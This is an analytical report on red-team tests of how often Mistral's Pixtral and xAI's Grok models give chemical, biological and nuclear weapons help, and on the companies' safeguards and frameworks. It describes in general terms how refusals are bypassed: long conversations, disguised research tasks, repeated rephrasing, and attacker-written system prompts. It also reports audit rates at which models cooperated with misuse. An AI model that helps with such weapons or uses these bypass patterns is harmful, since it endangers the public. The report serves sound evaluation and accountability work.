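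Enkrypt reported in its text that, on average, 68% of its harmful prompts, including those on child safety, succeeded against the Pixtral models. For CBRN prompts alone, the rate was 90%. The overall average is lower because the models did better on the child-safety prompts, so it is the wrong starting point for calculations about weapons.

The multiples are harder to reconcile. Enkrypt wrote in the findings that Pixtral-Large was 18 times more vulnerable to producing CBRN content than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The summary and the chart caption give 40 times for the two Pixtral models together, and the introduction and press release give "18 to 40 times". Enkrypt doesn't explain the range.

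Enkrypt's report also doesn't give the rivals' CBRN counts in its text, but a reader can estimate them from the ratios. If a Pixtral model gave 180 harmful answers, a ratio of 18 means that the rival gave 10. A ratio of 40 means that the rival gave 4.5, which is not a possible count, so Enkrypt must have rounded a figure.

Enkrypt applies each multiple to both rivals. The 90% would also fit well if each multiple belonged to a different rival, with one giving about 10 harmful answers and the other 4 or 5, but that reading conflicts with Enkrypt's wording.

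Alternatively, 18 might be the figure for Pixtral-Large and 40 for Pixtral-12B, against the same rival. Pixtral-12B's rate would then be more than twice Pixtral-Large's. Since no rate can exceed 100%, Pixtral-Large's could be at most 45%, and the average of the two at most 72.5%. The 90% would therefore have to describe Pixtral-12B alone. Enkrypt does write "the model" in the singular there, without saying which model it means. The explanation with two rivals seems more likely, but neither fits every sentence in the report.

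### A ratio that depends on a handful of answers

The rivals' exact count matters so much because it is the denominator of the ratio. In the table below, a Pixtral model is assumed to give 180 harmful answers, and only the rival's count changes.

| Rival's harmful answers out of 200 | Rival's rate | Pixtral's rate divided by the rival's | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 90 | 89 |
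| 4 | 2% | 45 | 88 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 36 | 87.5 |
| 6 | 3% | 30 | 87 |
| 10 | 5% | 18 | 85 |
| 20 | 10% | 9 | 80 |

If an evaluator reclassified one borderline response from the rival as harmful, making 5 harmful answers instead of 4, the ratio would fall from 45 to 36. The difference in percentage points would hardly change, so it is the better summary of what Enkrypt found. If the 90% figure holds for both Pixtral models, they answered about nine in ten dangerous prompts, while the rivals refused nearly all of them.

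Chance adds more uncertainty. If the rival gave 5 harmful answers out of 200, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5.7% for its underlying rate. Pixtral's 90% would then be about 16 to 110 times the rival's rate, a range that includes both of Enkrypt's multiples. Pixtral's rate is far more certain, since 180 out of 200 gives an interval of roughly 85% to 94%.

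Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat the 200 prompts as independent, and 200 prompts about four kinds of weapon must overlap a good deal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that questions in language model tests are often closely related, and that the usual shortcut for calculating error margins then fails. Enkrypt gives no error margins.

A larger sample would not solve every problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Microsoft, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must describe the same kind of thing, and the test must measure it accurately. The paper's example of failing the first condition is comparing one drug's survival rate after two years with another's after three.

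A red-teaming success rate can depend on the number of attempts, because some testers count a prompt as successful if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which *p* is 1%, so 90 attempts on the same model produce at least one success about 60% of the time. Enkrypt probably tested all the models the same way, but it does not say so.

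The ratio also depends on which model the testers used when they wrote the attacks. An attack refined until it works on Pixtral will tend to work less well on GPT-4o, even if a different attack that took the same effort would have succeeded there. Enkrypt doesn't explain how it developed its prompts. If it developed them on Pixtral, the ratio exaggerates the difference between the companies.

How the answers are judged can affect the result more than all of this. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in several ways. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program judged the answers by looking for the wording of a refusal, but 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether they were specific and convincing. The researchers also read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 repeated the request instead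 of answering it.

Enkrypt used human reviewers, who should notice when an answer is empty, so excluding such answers is unlikely to lower its 90% figure sharply. A stricter definition of harm could still lower it, but nobody outside Enkrypt can estimate by how much.

### Harmful content and usable instructions

Enkrypt says the Pixtral models often gave "highly detailed responses" about weapons. As with Grok's answers, this detail is not evidence that the procedures work.

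Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much less accurate a model's answers become when an attack gets past its refusals. They couldn't safely check whether weapon instructions were correct, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then attacked those refusals. All the attacks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but the answers were consistently worse than the same model's normal ones, with accuracy falling by as much as 92%.

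That result does not apply directly to Enkrypt's tests. A model loses accuracy when an attack forces it to answer in an unnatural way, and the loss might be small for a model that rarely refuses. But the result does show that the number of compliant answers can be very different from the number of correct ones. Enkrypt counted compliant answers and did not measure correctness or uplift.

Because the prompts were adversarial, the 90% figure does not measure how often Pixtral would produce something dangerous in ordinary conversations, where hardly anyone asks about nerve agents. This is only a limited defence of Pixtral, though, because the people a safeguard has to stop will rephrase a request until it works.

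According to its press release, Enkrypt also sells AI safety and compliance products that detect, remove and monitor threats. Its report ends by recommending continuous red-teaming, guardrails and monitoring, all of which the company offers. Enkrypt therefore benefits from alarming results and has a reason to prefer "40 times" to a difference in percentage points.

Enkrypt also chose what to publish. According to the press release, the exercise covered several multimodal models, but the report concentrates on two from one developer. Enkrypt's head of technology later wrote in *Multimodal AI at Risk* (Harshangi, 2025) that the risks "aren't unique to Mistral". The risks could still differ greatly between models, and the report doesn't show how other developers' image models would have ranked.

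None of this suggests that Enkrypt invented the counts. Anyone with an account could ask the same two models dangerous questions, and Mistral could have run its own test within days. If Pixtral had refused most such requests, Mistral could easily have rebutted the counts.

### The replies from Mistral and AWS

A Mistral spokesperson told Euronews that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety", that it was partnering on red-teaming with Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, and that it would examine the report in detail (Davies, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*). Mistral did not dispute the numbers. A Thorn spokesperson then told Euronews that it was not working with Mistral on any red-teaming at the time, though the two were in discussions.

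In the statement Euronews published, Mistral did not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the article's opening paragraph included the nerve agent example. Mistral also did not promise any change to the models. It may have said more than Euronews printed, or the journalist may have asked only about children.

Mistral did not object to the testing itself. Read literally, its terms forbade vulnerability tests on its platform, where Enkrypt had used Pixtral-12B.

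The response from AWS is even less detailed. ITEdgeNews' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack* has one line paraphrasing AWS as emphasising collaboration on safety measures to protect users. The article quotes nobody at AWS and mentions no filter, restriction or investigation. AWS ran the copy of Pixtral-Large that Enkrypt tested and could have added filters without Mistral's help.

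Enkrypt mentions no advance warning to either company. For its next CBRN study it did share the results with the developers before publishing.

### Ten models and 200 new prompts

Enkrypt repeated the exercise in 2025 with more models and only text prompts. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), all at Enkrypt, tested ten commercial models on 200 CBRN prompts, 50 each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They added 180 prompts from another organisation's benchmark and put every prompt to every model in three forms, which produced 11,400 answers. The three forms were a plain request, disguised wording, and a more elaborate attack.

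The paper addresses several complaints about the Pixtral report. Two raters classified each answer, and the paper reports their agreement as 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also lists the models' versions and settings. The definition of harm remained broad. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave dangerous content, with or without a warning, or if it merely repeated harmful material from the prompt.

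Mistral Small did worst, giving unsafe answers to 94% of the CBRN prompts overall and to between 89% and 96% depending on the form of the attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did best, with 13% overall and a range of 2% to 28%.

The ratio between the same two models also depends heavily on the test. In one experiment, Mistral's lowest rate is about 45 times as high as Claude's lowest, 2%, but only a little over 3 times as high as Claude's highest, 28%, so a headline could use either ratio.

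Mistral stood out most on the plain requests. Mistral Small gave unsafe answers to at least 89% of them, compared with 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 17% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Under the elaborate attack, GPT-4.1's rate rose to 84% and Llama's to 86%, close to Mistral's level. By Enkrypt's standard, Mistral Small had barely any safeguards, while the other two models had safeguards that a determined person could defeat.

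The wide definition of harm probably doesn't explain this. Kumar and colleagues sorted the unsafe answers by type and report that Mistral's model more often supplied dangerous content without hesitation or warning. The plain requests also weaken the objection that Enkrypt's results depend on clever prompts, but they don't show whether the content would have worked.

Enkrypt's figures changed between versions of this study, which is a reason for some caution. CIO Influence's *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study* describes an earlier release that lists a different Mistral model, Magistral-Medium, at 84.3%, GPT-4.1 at 72.8%, Cohere's Command-A at 70.4% and Claude Opus 4 at 14.3%. On those figures, Mistral's model did worst by a fairly small margin, and GPT-4.1 was much closer to it than to Claude.

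The release also gives the range across all models as 18.9% to 84.3%, as does Enkrypt AI's page for the study, *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*. Claude Opus 4's 14.3% is below that range. As in the Pixtral report, Enkrypt failed to check its numbers against each other. But a Mistral model came last in both versions.

A text-only test of Mistral Small in mid-2025 cannot confirm the results for Pixtral with image prompts. The closest to independent confirmation comes from Appen, whose employees wrote their own prompts and had no part in Enkrypt's work. In their first round, Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers about 62% of the time, compared with 39% for Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, 19% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the second round, which tested four newer models, Pixtral-Large was again the most vulnerable, but its rate was only about two to three times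 those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Appen's two papers also differ on the size of the gap between Pixtral-12B and GPT-4o in the first round. Van Doren and Ford report a 62% success rate for Pixtral-12B, about three times their figure for GPT-4o. Ford and colleagues put GPT-4o at 4% to 7% for the same round, which makes Pixtral's rate 11 to 15 times as high. Both papers used the same model answers, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers turned human ratings into a success rate.

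Ford and colleagues also warn that Claude had low rates largely because it often refused. That could be a fault in a writing assistant, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on such a test. But refusing is the correct response to a request for help with a chemical weapon, and Van Doren and Ford argue that testers should count it as a safety result in its own right.

Pixtral models came last in both of Appen's rounds, in which people rated the answers blind. This makes it unlikely that Enkrypt got its result only through a biased choice of prompts or judges. However, Appen's prompts were not about CBRN weapons, so they cannot confirm Enkrypt's 90%. The LessWrong post *Hannibal Mistral* reports that Mistral's models up to May 2026 still had weak refusals, although their default behaviour had become somewhat safer.

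## xAI's safeguards after Grok 3, and what later tests of Grok found

xAI released its next main model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025, less than five months after users complained that Grok 3 would explain how to make chemical weapons. It again published no safety report with the launch, as Nolan pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). An outside tester reported within days that Grok 4 had few working safeguards against dangerous requests. By the middle of the month xAI had added simple filters for chemical and biological queries, which the tester found inadequate.

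xAI gave its own account on 20 August, when it published its finished risk framework and its first model card on the same day. The framework was three months later than xAI had promised in the February draft. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company admits that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". It mentions neither Grok 3 nor chemical weapons there, but in its safety documents this is the closest it comes to acknowledging what Ekenstam and others had reported.

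### What Grok 4 was supposed to withhold

In the August framework, xAI names five points at which it restricts Grok's help with biological and chemical weapons:

- planning a weapon
- getting around controls on supplies and equipment
- obtaining or making certain pathogens and chemicals
- understanding how to alter a pathogen's dangerous traits
- carrying out certain laboratory methods

xAI relies on official lists for the materials, including the American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins and Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It chose the five points with outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. xAI reasons that anyone making a weapon has to get past these points, so a model that withholds help with them slows the whole project.

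xAI's restrictions are most detailed on biology. The laboratory methods they list all involve pathogens, while chemical weapons are covered under planning, equipment and materials. xAI set no such restrictions for radiological and nuclear weapons, arguing that governments guard the materials so closely that nobody could act on Grok's answers. It also did not test what Grok 4 knew about either subject.

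xAI enforces the restrictions in two ways. Its basic refusal policy tells Grok to decline when a request shows clear intent to cause severe harm. xAI puts this policy in the system prompt, and Grok reasons about it before replying. The company concedes in the card that intent is often hard to tell from curiosity, so a person who states no purpose may well get an answer under the policy.

The filters, which are also AI models, screen conversations by subject instead. When one detects a restricted topic, the user gets a short message declining to answer. If a curious student asks about a restricted laboratory method, the refusal policy gives Grok no clear reason to decline, but the filter should still block the question. If somebody announces a planned attack in words that the filter misses, Grok should refuse because of the stated intent. A request that hides both its purpose and its subject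 could get past both safeguards.

The system prompt had become far more important since February, when xAI apparently put no lasting instruction about weapons in it. Its new importance created a problem, because developers usually write their own system prompts when they build Grok into a product. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) describes the company's solution, a fixed text at the start of the prompt that reminds the model of the safety policy.

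xAI tested Grok 4's refusals with thousands of harmful requests in six languages and had another model judge the replies. Grok 4 answered so few that the rate rounds to 0.00. When xAI added attacks meant to defeat the refusals, the rate rose to 0.01 at most. These requests covered many kinds of crime, so the result is not specific to weapons. They also showed clear intent, which is the kind of request that the refusal policy is best placed to catch.

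Without safeguards, the consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71% on the test of practical virology, more than three times the expert virologists' score, and 85% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry. In August, xAI still used the virology test, along with tests of hazardous knowledge, laboratory procedures and hacking, but unlike in the February draft, it didn't propose a maximum score for any of them. xAI held that a high score shows an ability to help with weapons, and that the actual risk depends on the safeguards.

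This makes the quality of the safeguards decisive, and xAI published little about it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that xAI explained neither what its filters were nor how good they were. The first objection is a little harsh, since the framework does describe the filters in outline, but the second is fair because the Grok 4 card gives no error rate for them. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the framework as a whole more harshly, but it treats xAI's handling of misuse as less important than its neglect of the danger that an AI system escapes human control.

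### One answer in twenty

The August framework sets only one numerical limit on answers about weapons. xAI and SecureBio wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry, and a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones to meet xAI's standard for deployment.

This limit seems lax for weapons of mass destruction. If a model answers restricted questions at a rate just under the 5% limit, and each attempt is independent, a person has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20) and about a 95% chance in 60.

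In xAI's defence, one restricted answer is not enough to make a weapon. If a project needed ten such answers and the person asked for each only once, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in ten trillion, assuming the attempts were independent. But real users can rephrase a question until it works, and a wording that succeeds once will probably succeed again, so the attempts are not independent. The limit therefore gives decent protection against someone who gives up easily, but much less against someone who persists.

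The limit is also an average. If chemistry made up a tenth of the restricted questions, a model could answer almost half of the chemistry questions, refuse every biology question and still pass. xAI has not published the proportions. Even so, the limit fills a gap in the February draft, which had no limit for chemistry. xAI published the limit and the Grok 4 card on the same day, but the card does not include Grok 4's result on this test.

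### What California's law changed

xAI issued the framework again on 30 December 2025 under a new name, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. Two days later, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. It requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. xAI states near the top of the December text that the framework complies with the Act. Given the name, the date and that statement, the law almost certainly prompted the new version.

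xAI's main restrictions on weapons date from August, before California's governor signed the Act, so the law did not prompt them. In December, xAI kept the filters, the limit of 1 in 20 and the list of restricted points. The only visible edit to the list is that xAI no longer states that there are five points.

The December framework is much more specific than the February draft. It covers the models xAI was selling, names topics and gives a specific number, although xAI had made nearly all of these changes by August. The company had also dropped circuit breakers from its list of safeguards and added system prompts.

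The Act did change xAI's definition of a catastrophe. xAI kept the draft's threshold of more than a hundred deaths in August, but in December replaced it with the statute's, which counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It kept the alternative threshold of a billion dollars of damage. The change matters particularly for chemical weapons, which often injure far more people than they kill. A chemical attack that killed ten people and seriously injured sixty would meet the new definition but not the old one.

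xAI also added some detail about supervision. The employees responsible for each risk now have to carry out periodic audits, and xAI lists the ways in which it might learn of a serious incident, including alerts about public comments on X. Ekenstam had used that channel in February. Within weeks of the new framework, xAI had another public complaint about chemical weapons to deal with.

### LBC's investigation

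The British broadcaster LBC reported that Grok would give instructions for making ricin, nitrogen mustard and chlorine gas, as well as information on anthrax. The report apparently dates from January 2026, since it describes the media regulator Ofcom's investigation of X, which began that month, as recent news. LBC got the answers from Grok in less than five minutes. When LBC tried to repeat the results with other popular chatbots, their safeguards prevented it.

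Henrys does not name the version of Grok, or say whether LBC used the website, an app or Grok on X. The most likely version is Grok 4.1. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025), xAI says that the model has input filters for biological and chemical weapons, which the company trained on artificial examples, real user data and attacks devised with Grok's help. So the product probably had safeguards of the kind that users had found missing or inadequate in earlier versions. Grok told LBC that biosecurity rules restrict detailed production instructions and tried to turn the conversation to safer subjects, but LBC found this easy to get around.

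LBC's evidence is better than Ekenstam's in one respect, because LBC consulted specialists, who confirmed that the guidance on ricin could cause serious harm, including to the person trying to make it. This doesn't show that the instructions work, since a bad recipe can poison its maker without producing a weapon. Henrys reports no similar assessment of the answers about the other three agents. The article also doesn't give the number of attempts or name the other chatbots, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

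Lennie Phillips of the defence institute RUSI, who had investigated Syria's chemical weapons for the international watchdog, was the most worried of the specialists. In RUSI's version of his comments, Grok removes "the mystery of lab work" and makes the authorities less likely to catch the person using it. James Milnes, a former specialist for NATO and the British defence ministry, was the sceptic, though he accepted that AI could speed up learning.

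Alexander Ghionis of the University of Sussex said that a fluent, confident answer can make a weapon seem feasible long before it is. That false impression would reduce the danger if the person failed and gave up, but it may also lead someone to start work on a weapon and hurt people in the attempt. None of the three measured uplift, and LBC did not compare Grok with a search engine.

The UK government called the findings "deeply concerning" and said xAI was "yet again" failing to act responsibly. A spokesperson said the government had raised the matter with xAI directly and expected "immediate, robust action". The spokesperson added that developing chemical or biological weapons is a crime and that the law requires online platforms to act against illegal content. LBC's report mentions no deadline or penalty for the weapons answers. Ofcom's investigation of X had followed an outcry over sexualised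 deepfakes.

Neither X nor xAI gave LBC a substantive reply before publication. LBC received an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies."

### How xAI's figures and LBC's findings can both be true

xAI's figures seem at first to leave little room for LBC's results. Suppose that the version LBC used answered 1% of dangerous requests, the highest rate in xAI's tests of Grok 4's refusals, and that LBC made ten independent attempts for each of the four agents. The chance of getting at least one answer for every agent would be (1 − 0.99^10)^4, or about 1 in 12,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. LBC must have been asking in a way, or using a product, that xAI's test did not represent.

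The main difference is probably the form of the conversation. xAI's refusal test for Grok 4.1 used single requests with no prior conversation. Henrys quotes a reply in which Grok refers to "prior discussions" of two toxins, so LBC was evidently well into an exchange. A model can refuse a blunt opening request but comply later, when the purpose is less obvious.

xAI's own later research supports this explanation. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company reports the usual refusal test, on which Grok 4.20's failure rate rounds to 0.00, or to 0.02 at most under attack. It also reports an automated audit, in which a program builds detailed scenarios to pressure the model into bad behaviour. In the chat scenarios, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 14% of the time and Grok 4 did so 19% of the time. For Grok 4.1, the model that LBC probably used, the rate was 33%.

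The audit covered misuse in general, so the 33% is not a rate for chemical weapons. The audit may also have left out the filters, which could have stopped some of the worst answers. But it shows that one company, testing the same family of models, could get a rate near zero from a fixed list of requests and a third from scenarios that put the model under pressure.

The product LBC tested may have differed too. xAI's August figures cover Grok 4 on xAI's own website and in its service for developers, but not Grok on X, so they don't apply to LBC's test if it used Grok on X.

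A difference in what counts as harmful is a weaker explanation. It might account for chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that is not on the treaty's schedules. But ricin and nitrogen mustard are in Schedule 1, and anthrax is on the American list. Instructions for making these three fall within what xAI had said it would withhold.

xAI does not mention LBC in the Grok 4.20 card. It says that its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but gives no number. That claim does not cover indirect requests, which are the likely explanation for LBC's success. xAI also calls the filters "initial mitigations", which is odd because it had announced filters for all its products eight months earlier. It gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 and asked them to focus on catastrophic risks, but the card neither names them nor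 gives their results on refusals.

But the card also reports that Grok 4.20 completed 30% of the tasks in a test of malicious requests to AI agents, which carry out a job in several steps, compared with 14% for Grok 4. When the system prompt itself encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of the audit scenarios, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributes the increase to the fact that the newer model follows system prompts more closely. Mainly developers could exploit this weakness, since they can write system prompts, and it probably did not contribute to what LBC found.

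### The framework of June 2026

xAI issued another framework on 30 June 2026, this time written largely in the vocabulary of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The limit of 1 in 20 is gone. So are the list of restricted points and the names of the tests for dangerous knowledge. xAI promises instead to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety, and refers to thresholds and risk tiers without giving a figure for any of them.

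xAI may still use the old limit internally. But the August and December frameworks gave outsiders a number to hold the company to, and the June framework does not.

xAI also changed the test for its "heightened safeguards". Earlier versions went by how risky a request was. The June version applies them to requests that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. This brings the framework closer to xAI's weapons clause, and it inherits the same difficulty. A careful person with bad intentions will not demonstrate them.

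The June text is stricter in other ways. One of xAI's examples of what triggers the safeguards is now help with synthesizing common chemical warfare agents, whereas its earlier examples concerned mass violence in general. xAI has also removed the exception for information anyone could find with an internet search. It could easily have cited that exception in answer to LBC, since Milnes thought most of the knowledge had been public for years.

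### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, after Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The legal entity is still XAI LLC. The company has begun to publish its model cards sooner after launch. The Grok 4 card came out six weeks after the model. Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and its card is dated 14 July. The Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August, the day the model launched.

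SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) are the first cards discussed here to give separate refusal rates for biological and chemical weapons. With all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests. It therefore answered about 33 of every 1,000 chemistry requests, which would have met the old limit if the old and new questions were equally hard. Grok 4.6 refused 100% of both kinds of request, and 97.9% of radiological and nuclear requests in a test run by the company Scale AI.

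A score of 100% is stronger evidence when the test contains more questions, and SpaceXAI does not give the number. If a model refuses to answer all of *n* independent questions, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. That would be about 3% for 100 questions and 0.3% for 1,000.

SpaceXAI also tested Grok 4.6 under attack, and its card is the first of these to give a separate result for long conversations, which probably explain LBC's findings. Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 1.0% of the long-conversation attacks. On the company's standard set of attacks, the rate fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but on StrongREJECT, a test designed by outside researchers, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. None of these results is specific to weapons.

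Two statements in the Grok 4.6 card deserve some scepticism. SpaceXAI writes that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but the June framework contains no numerical thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test without safeguards, more than four times the example ceiling in the February 2025 draft. The company also writes that filters for biological and chemical weapons operate on "some deployment surfaces", meaning some of the products through which people use the model, but it doesn't specify which products lack them. In August 2025 it had claimed that all of them had filters.

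At launch, Grok 4.6 was available to developers, in programming tools and in add-ins for office software, but not yet in the Grok apps or on X, where SpaceXAI planned to release it later. Grok 4.6's results therefore do not show what LBC would have found if it had repeated its investigation on the consumer product in August.

### An outside test with disguised requests

More recently, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Grok 4.6 on 46 tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a biological hazard, mixed with routine biological work. According to SpaceXAI's post about the results, *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model that LatchBio tested exceeded 50% on both.

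Less than three weeks earlier, SpaceXAI had reported that the same model refused 100% of dangerous biology requests. The two results are compatible, because recognising a dangerous question is much easier than recognising a dangerous project within plausible research. The table shows how much the type of test affects the result.

| Test | Model | Type of request | Share not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
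| xAI, August 2025 | Grok 4, website | Single harmful requests | 0% |
| xAI, August 2025 | Grok 4, website | The same requests with attacks added | 1% |
| xAI's audit, April 2026 | Grok 4.1, chat | Scenarios that pressure the model | 33% |
| xAI's audit, April 2026 | Grok 4.20, chat | Scenarios that pressure the model | 14% |
| SpaceXAI, August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Dangerous chemistry and biology requests | 0% |
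| SpaceXAI, August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Attacks over long conversations | 1% |
| LatchBio, September 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Hazardous biology tasks disguised as research | 41% |

The 41% does not show how much useful help Grok 4.6 gave, because SpaceXAI does not say how many of the tasks it completed correctly when it did not refuse. LatchBio designed the tasks to be hard to recognise, and the other models either refused fewer of them or did worse on routine work. The tasks are all biological, so they do not show how well Grok 4.6 would recognise a disguised request about chemical weapons.

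SpaceXAI could raise the refusal rate by making the model more suspicious, but the model would then block more legitimate research. In the same post, the company says it considers excessive refusal as serious a risk as helping with misuse. That position is defensible for biology as a whole, where a refusal might delay work on an outbreak, but much harder to defend for the substances on xAI's restricted lists, because few people legitimately need a chatbot's help in making them.

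SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes some of the changes as safety upgrades. LatchBio's published result is for the previous model.

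## Mistral's safeguards after the Pixtral report, and the limits set by open weights

Mistral could not repair its Pixtral models overnight the way xAI had repaired Grok 3, because it had released both as open-weight models months before Enkrypt AI published its report in May 2025. A repair on Mistral's platform would not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

Mistral does not seem to have made even that partial repair. In late 2026 its documentation still listed the two models as versions 24.09 and 24.11, numbered for their release months in 2024, and listed no later Pixtral. According to Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, it makes no silent updates to models in general use, although the policy may be newer than Enkrypt's report. Mistral could also have tightened the filters around the hosted models without changing the models themselves, and outsiders would struggle to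 detect that.

Mistral's documentation page *Pixtral 12B* gives 2 December 2025 as the model's deprecation date and recommends a newer small model. Mistral deprecated Pixtral Large on 27 February 2026 in favour of Mistral Medium 3.5. Neither model's page gives a safety reason. Each date falls about 15 months after the model's release, which looks like a routine schedule.

A deprecated model keeps working until a later retirement date, and both pages still carried the "deprecated" label in autumn 2026. The hosting company Vercel was selling access to Pixtral 12B in June. Customers could therefore probably still use the hosted models more than a year after the report.

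Mistral had never claimed that Pixtral 12B had guardrails. It wrote on the download page that the model "does not have any moderation mechanisms" and that the company hoped to work on guardrails with the community. This was an honest warning to developers choosing a model for a product, but it could also attract people looking for a model without guardrails.

### Who switches the safeguards on

Mistral already had a moderation tool when Enkrypt ran its tests. It released the tool to developers in November 2024 as a separate AI model that sorts text into nine categories, and said it used the same tool to moderate its chat assistant, Le Chat (Mistral, 2024). Developers who build on Mistral's platform decide for themselves whether to use it.

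A newer version, dated March 2026 by its name, has eleven categories. The changes Mistral lists include "Dangerous", "Criminal" and "Jailbreaking", the last for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. No category is specific to CBRN weapons. A request for nerve agent instructions would presumably count as dangerous or criminal, but Mistral's documentation includes no error rate for such requests.

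Mistral has since recommended "custom guardrails", which its *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes. A customer attaches moderation rules to a request, and a classifier scores the request from 0 to 1 in each category. If a score exceeds the customer's threshold, Mistral blocks the request before it reaches the model. Setting a threshold to 1 turns that category off. Customers can also have the classifier ignore every category they haven't listed.

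These guardrails check only the request, so a customer who wants to screen Pixtral's answers has to send them to the moderation service separately and decide what to do with the scores. The classifier also reads only text, so it would presumably miss instructions inside a picture sent to Pixtral.

Mistral's terms of February 2025 mentioned output filters that some customers could turn off on their own responsibility. Mistral's *Additional Terms* (2025), in force from 28 November, contain no such clause. They let Mistral automatically monitor use on its own infrastructure, but the section for customers who run the products on their own machines has no such provision for monitoring.

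The optional safety prompt was a simpler measure. When a developer switched it on, Mistral added a few sentences before the conversation telling the model to be careful and avoid harmful content. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* reports that, with the prompt on, the company's models declined every question in a set of adversarial prompts, but it doesn't give the number of prompts or their subjects. Mistral has since deprecated the feature in favour of the guardrails.

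On the same page, Mistral shows customers how to make a model classify text. The sample category for physical harm begins with "weapons development, military and warfare", the same words as in Mistral's weapons clause. Customers can use this example to turn the clause into a safeguard, but they don't have to.

In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a classifier that reads images as well as text. The customer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture and its caption are a request for help with a chemical weapon, and the classifier returns a score, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that the company does not host the classifier, so it could close the image gap only for customers who install it.

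| Safeguard | Who applies it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Mistral, before release | Built into the model |
| Moderation in Le Chat | Mistral | Text |
| Custom guardrails | Customer, on Mistral's platform | Text requests only |
| Moderation service | Customer | Text requests and answers |
| Safety prompt (deprecated) | Customer | Nothing; it instructs the model |
| Filters on Amazon Bedrock | AWS or its customer | Depends on their settings |
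| Shieldstral | Whoever installs it | Text and images |

Most of these tools work only if the customer turns them on. This suits a hospital or a games company that knows its users and wants its own rules, but a customer who wants to misuse the model can leave the filter off. Mistral would then depend on the model's refusals, which were weak, and on its own monitoring, about which it publishes little.

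### Two licences and no recall

Mistral released Pixtral 12B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that Mistral's *Model weights* describes as permitting use "without any constraints". It released Pixtral Large under its own Mistral Research License, and anyone who wants to use that model for a purpose the licence does not authorise must ask Mistral for another one. This requirement protects Mistral's sales, but it does not stop someone planning a chemical attack, because that person will not ask for a commercial licence.

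Mistral also said in *Model weights* that its open models were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. The page was still online in October 2025, five months after Enkrypt's report.

Pixtral 12B is easier to run privately than Pixtral Large. In compressed form, it needs 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has. Pixtral Large needs about 250 gigabytes, so it requires a server with several processors. When someone runs either model privately, Mistral cannot read the conversations and has no account to close. The moderation tools are absent unless the user adds them.

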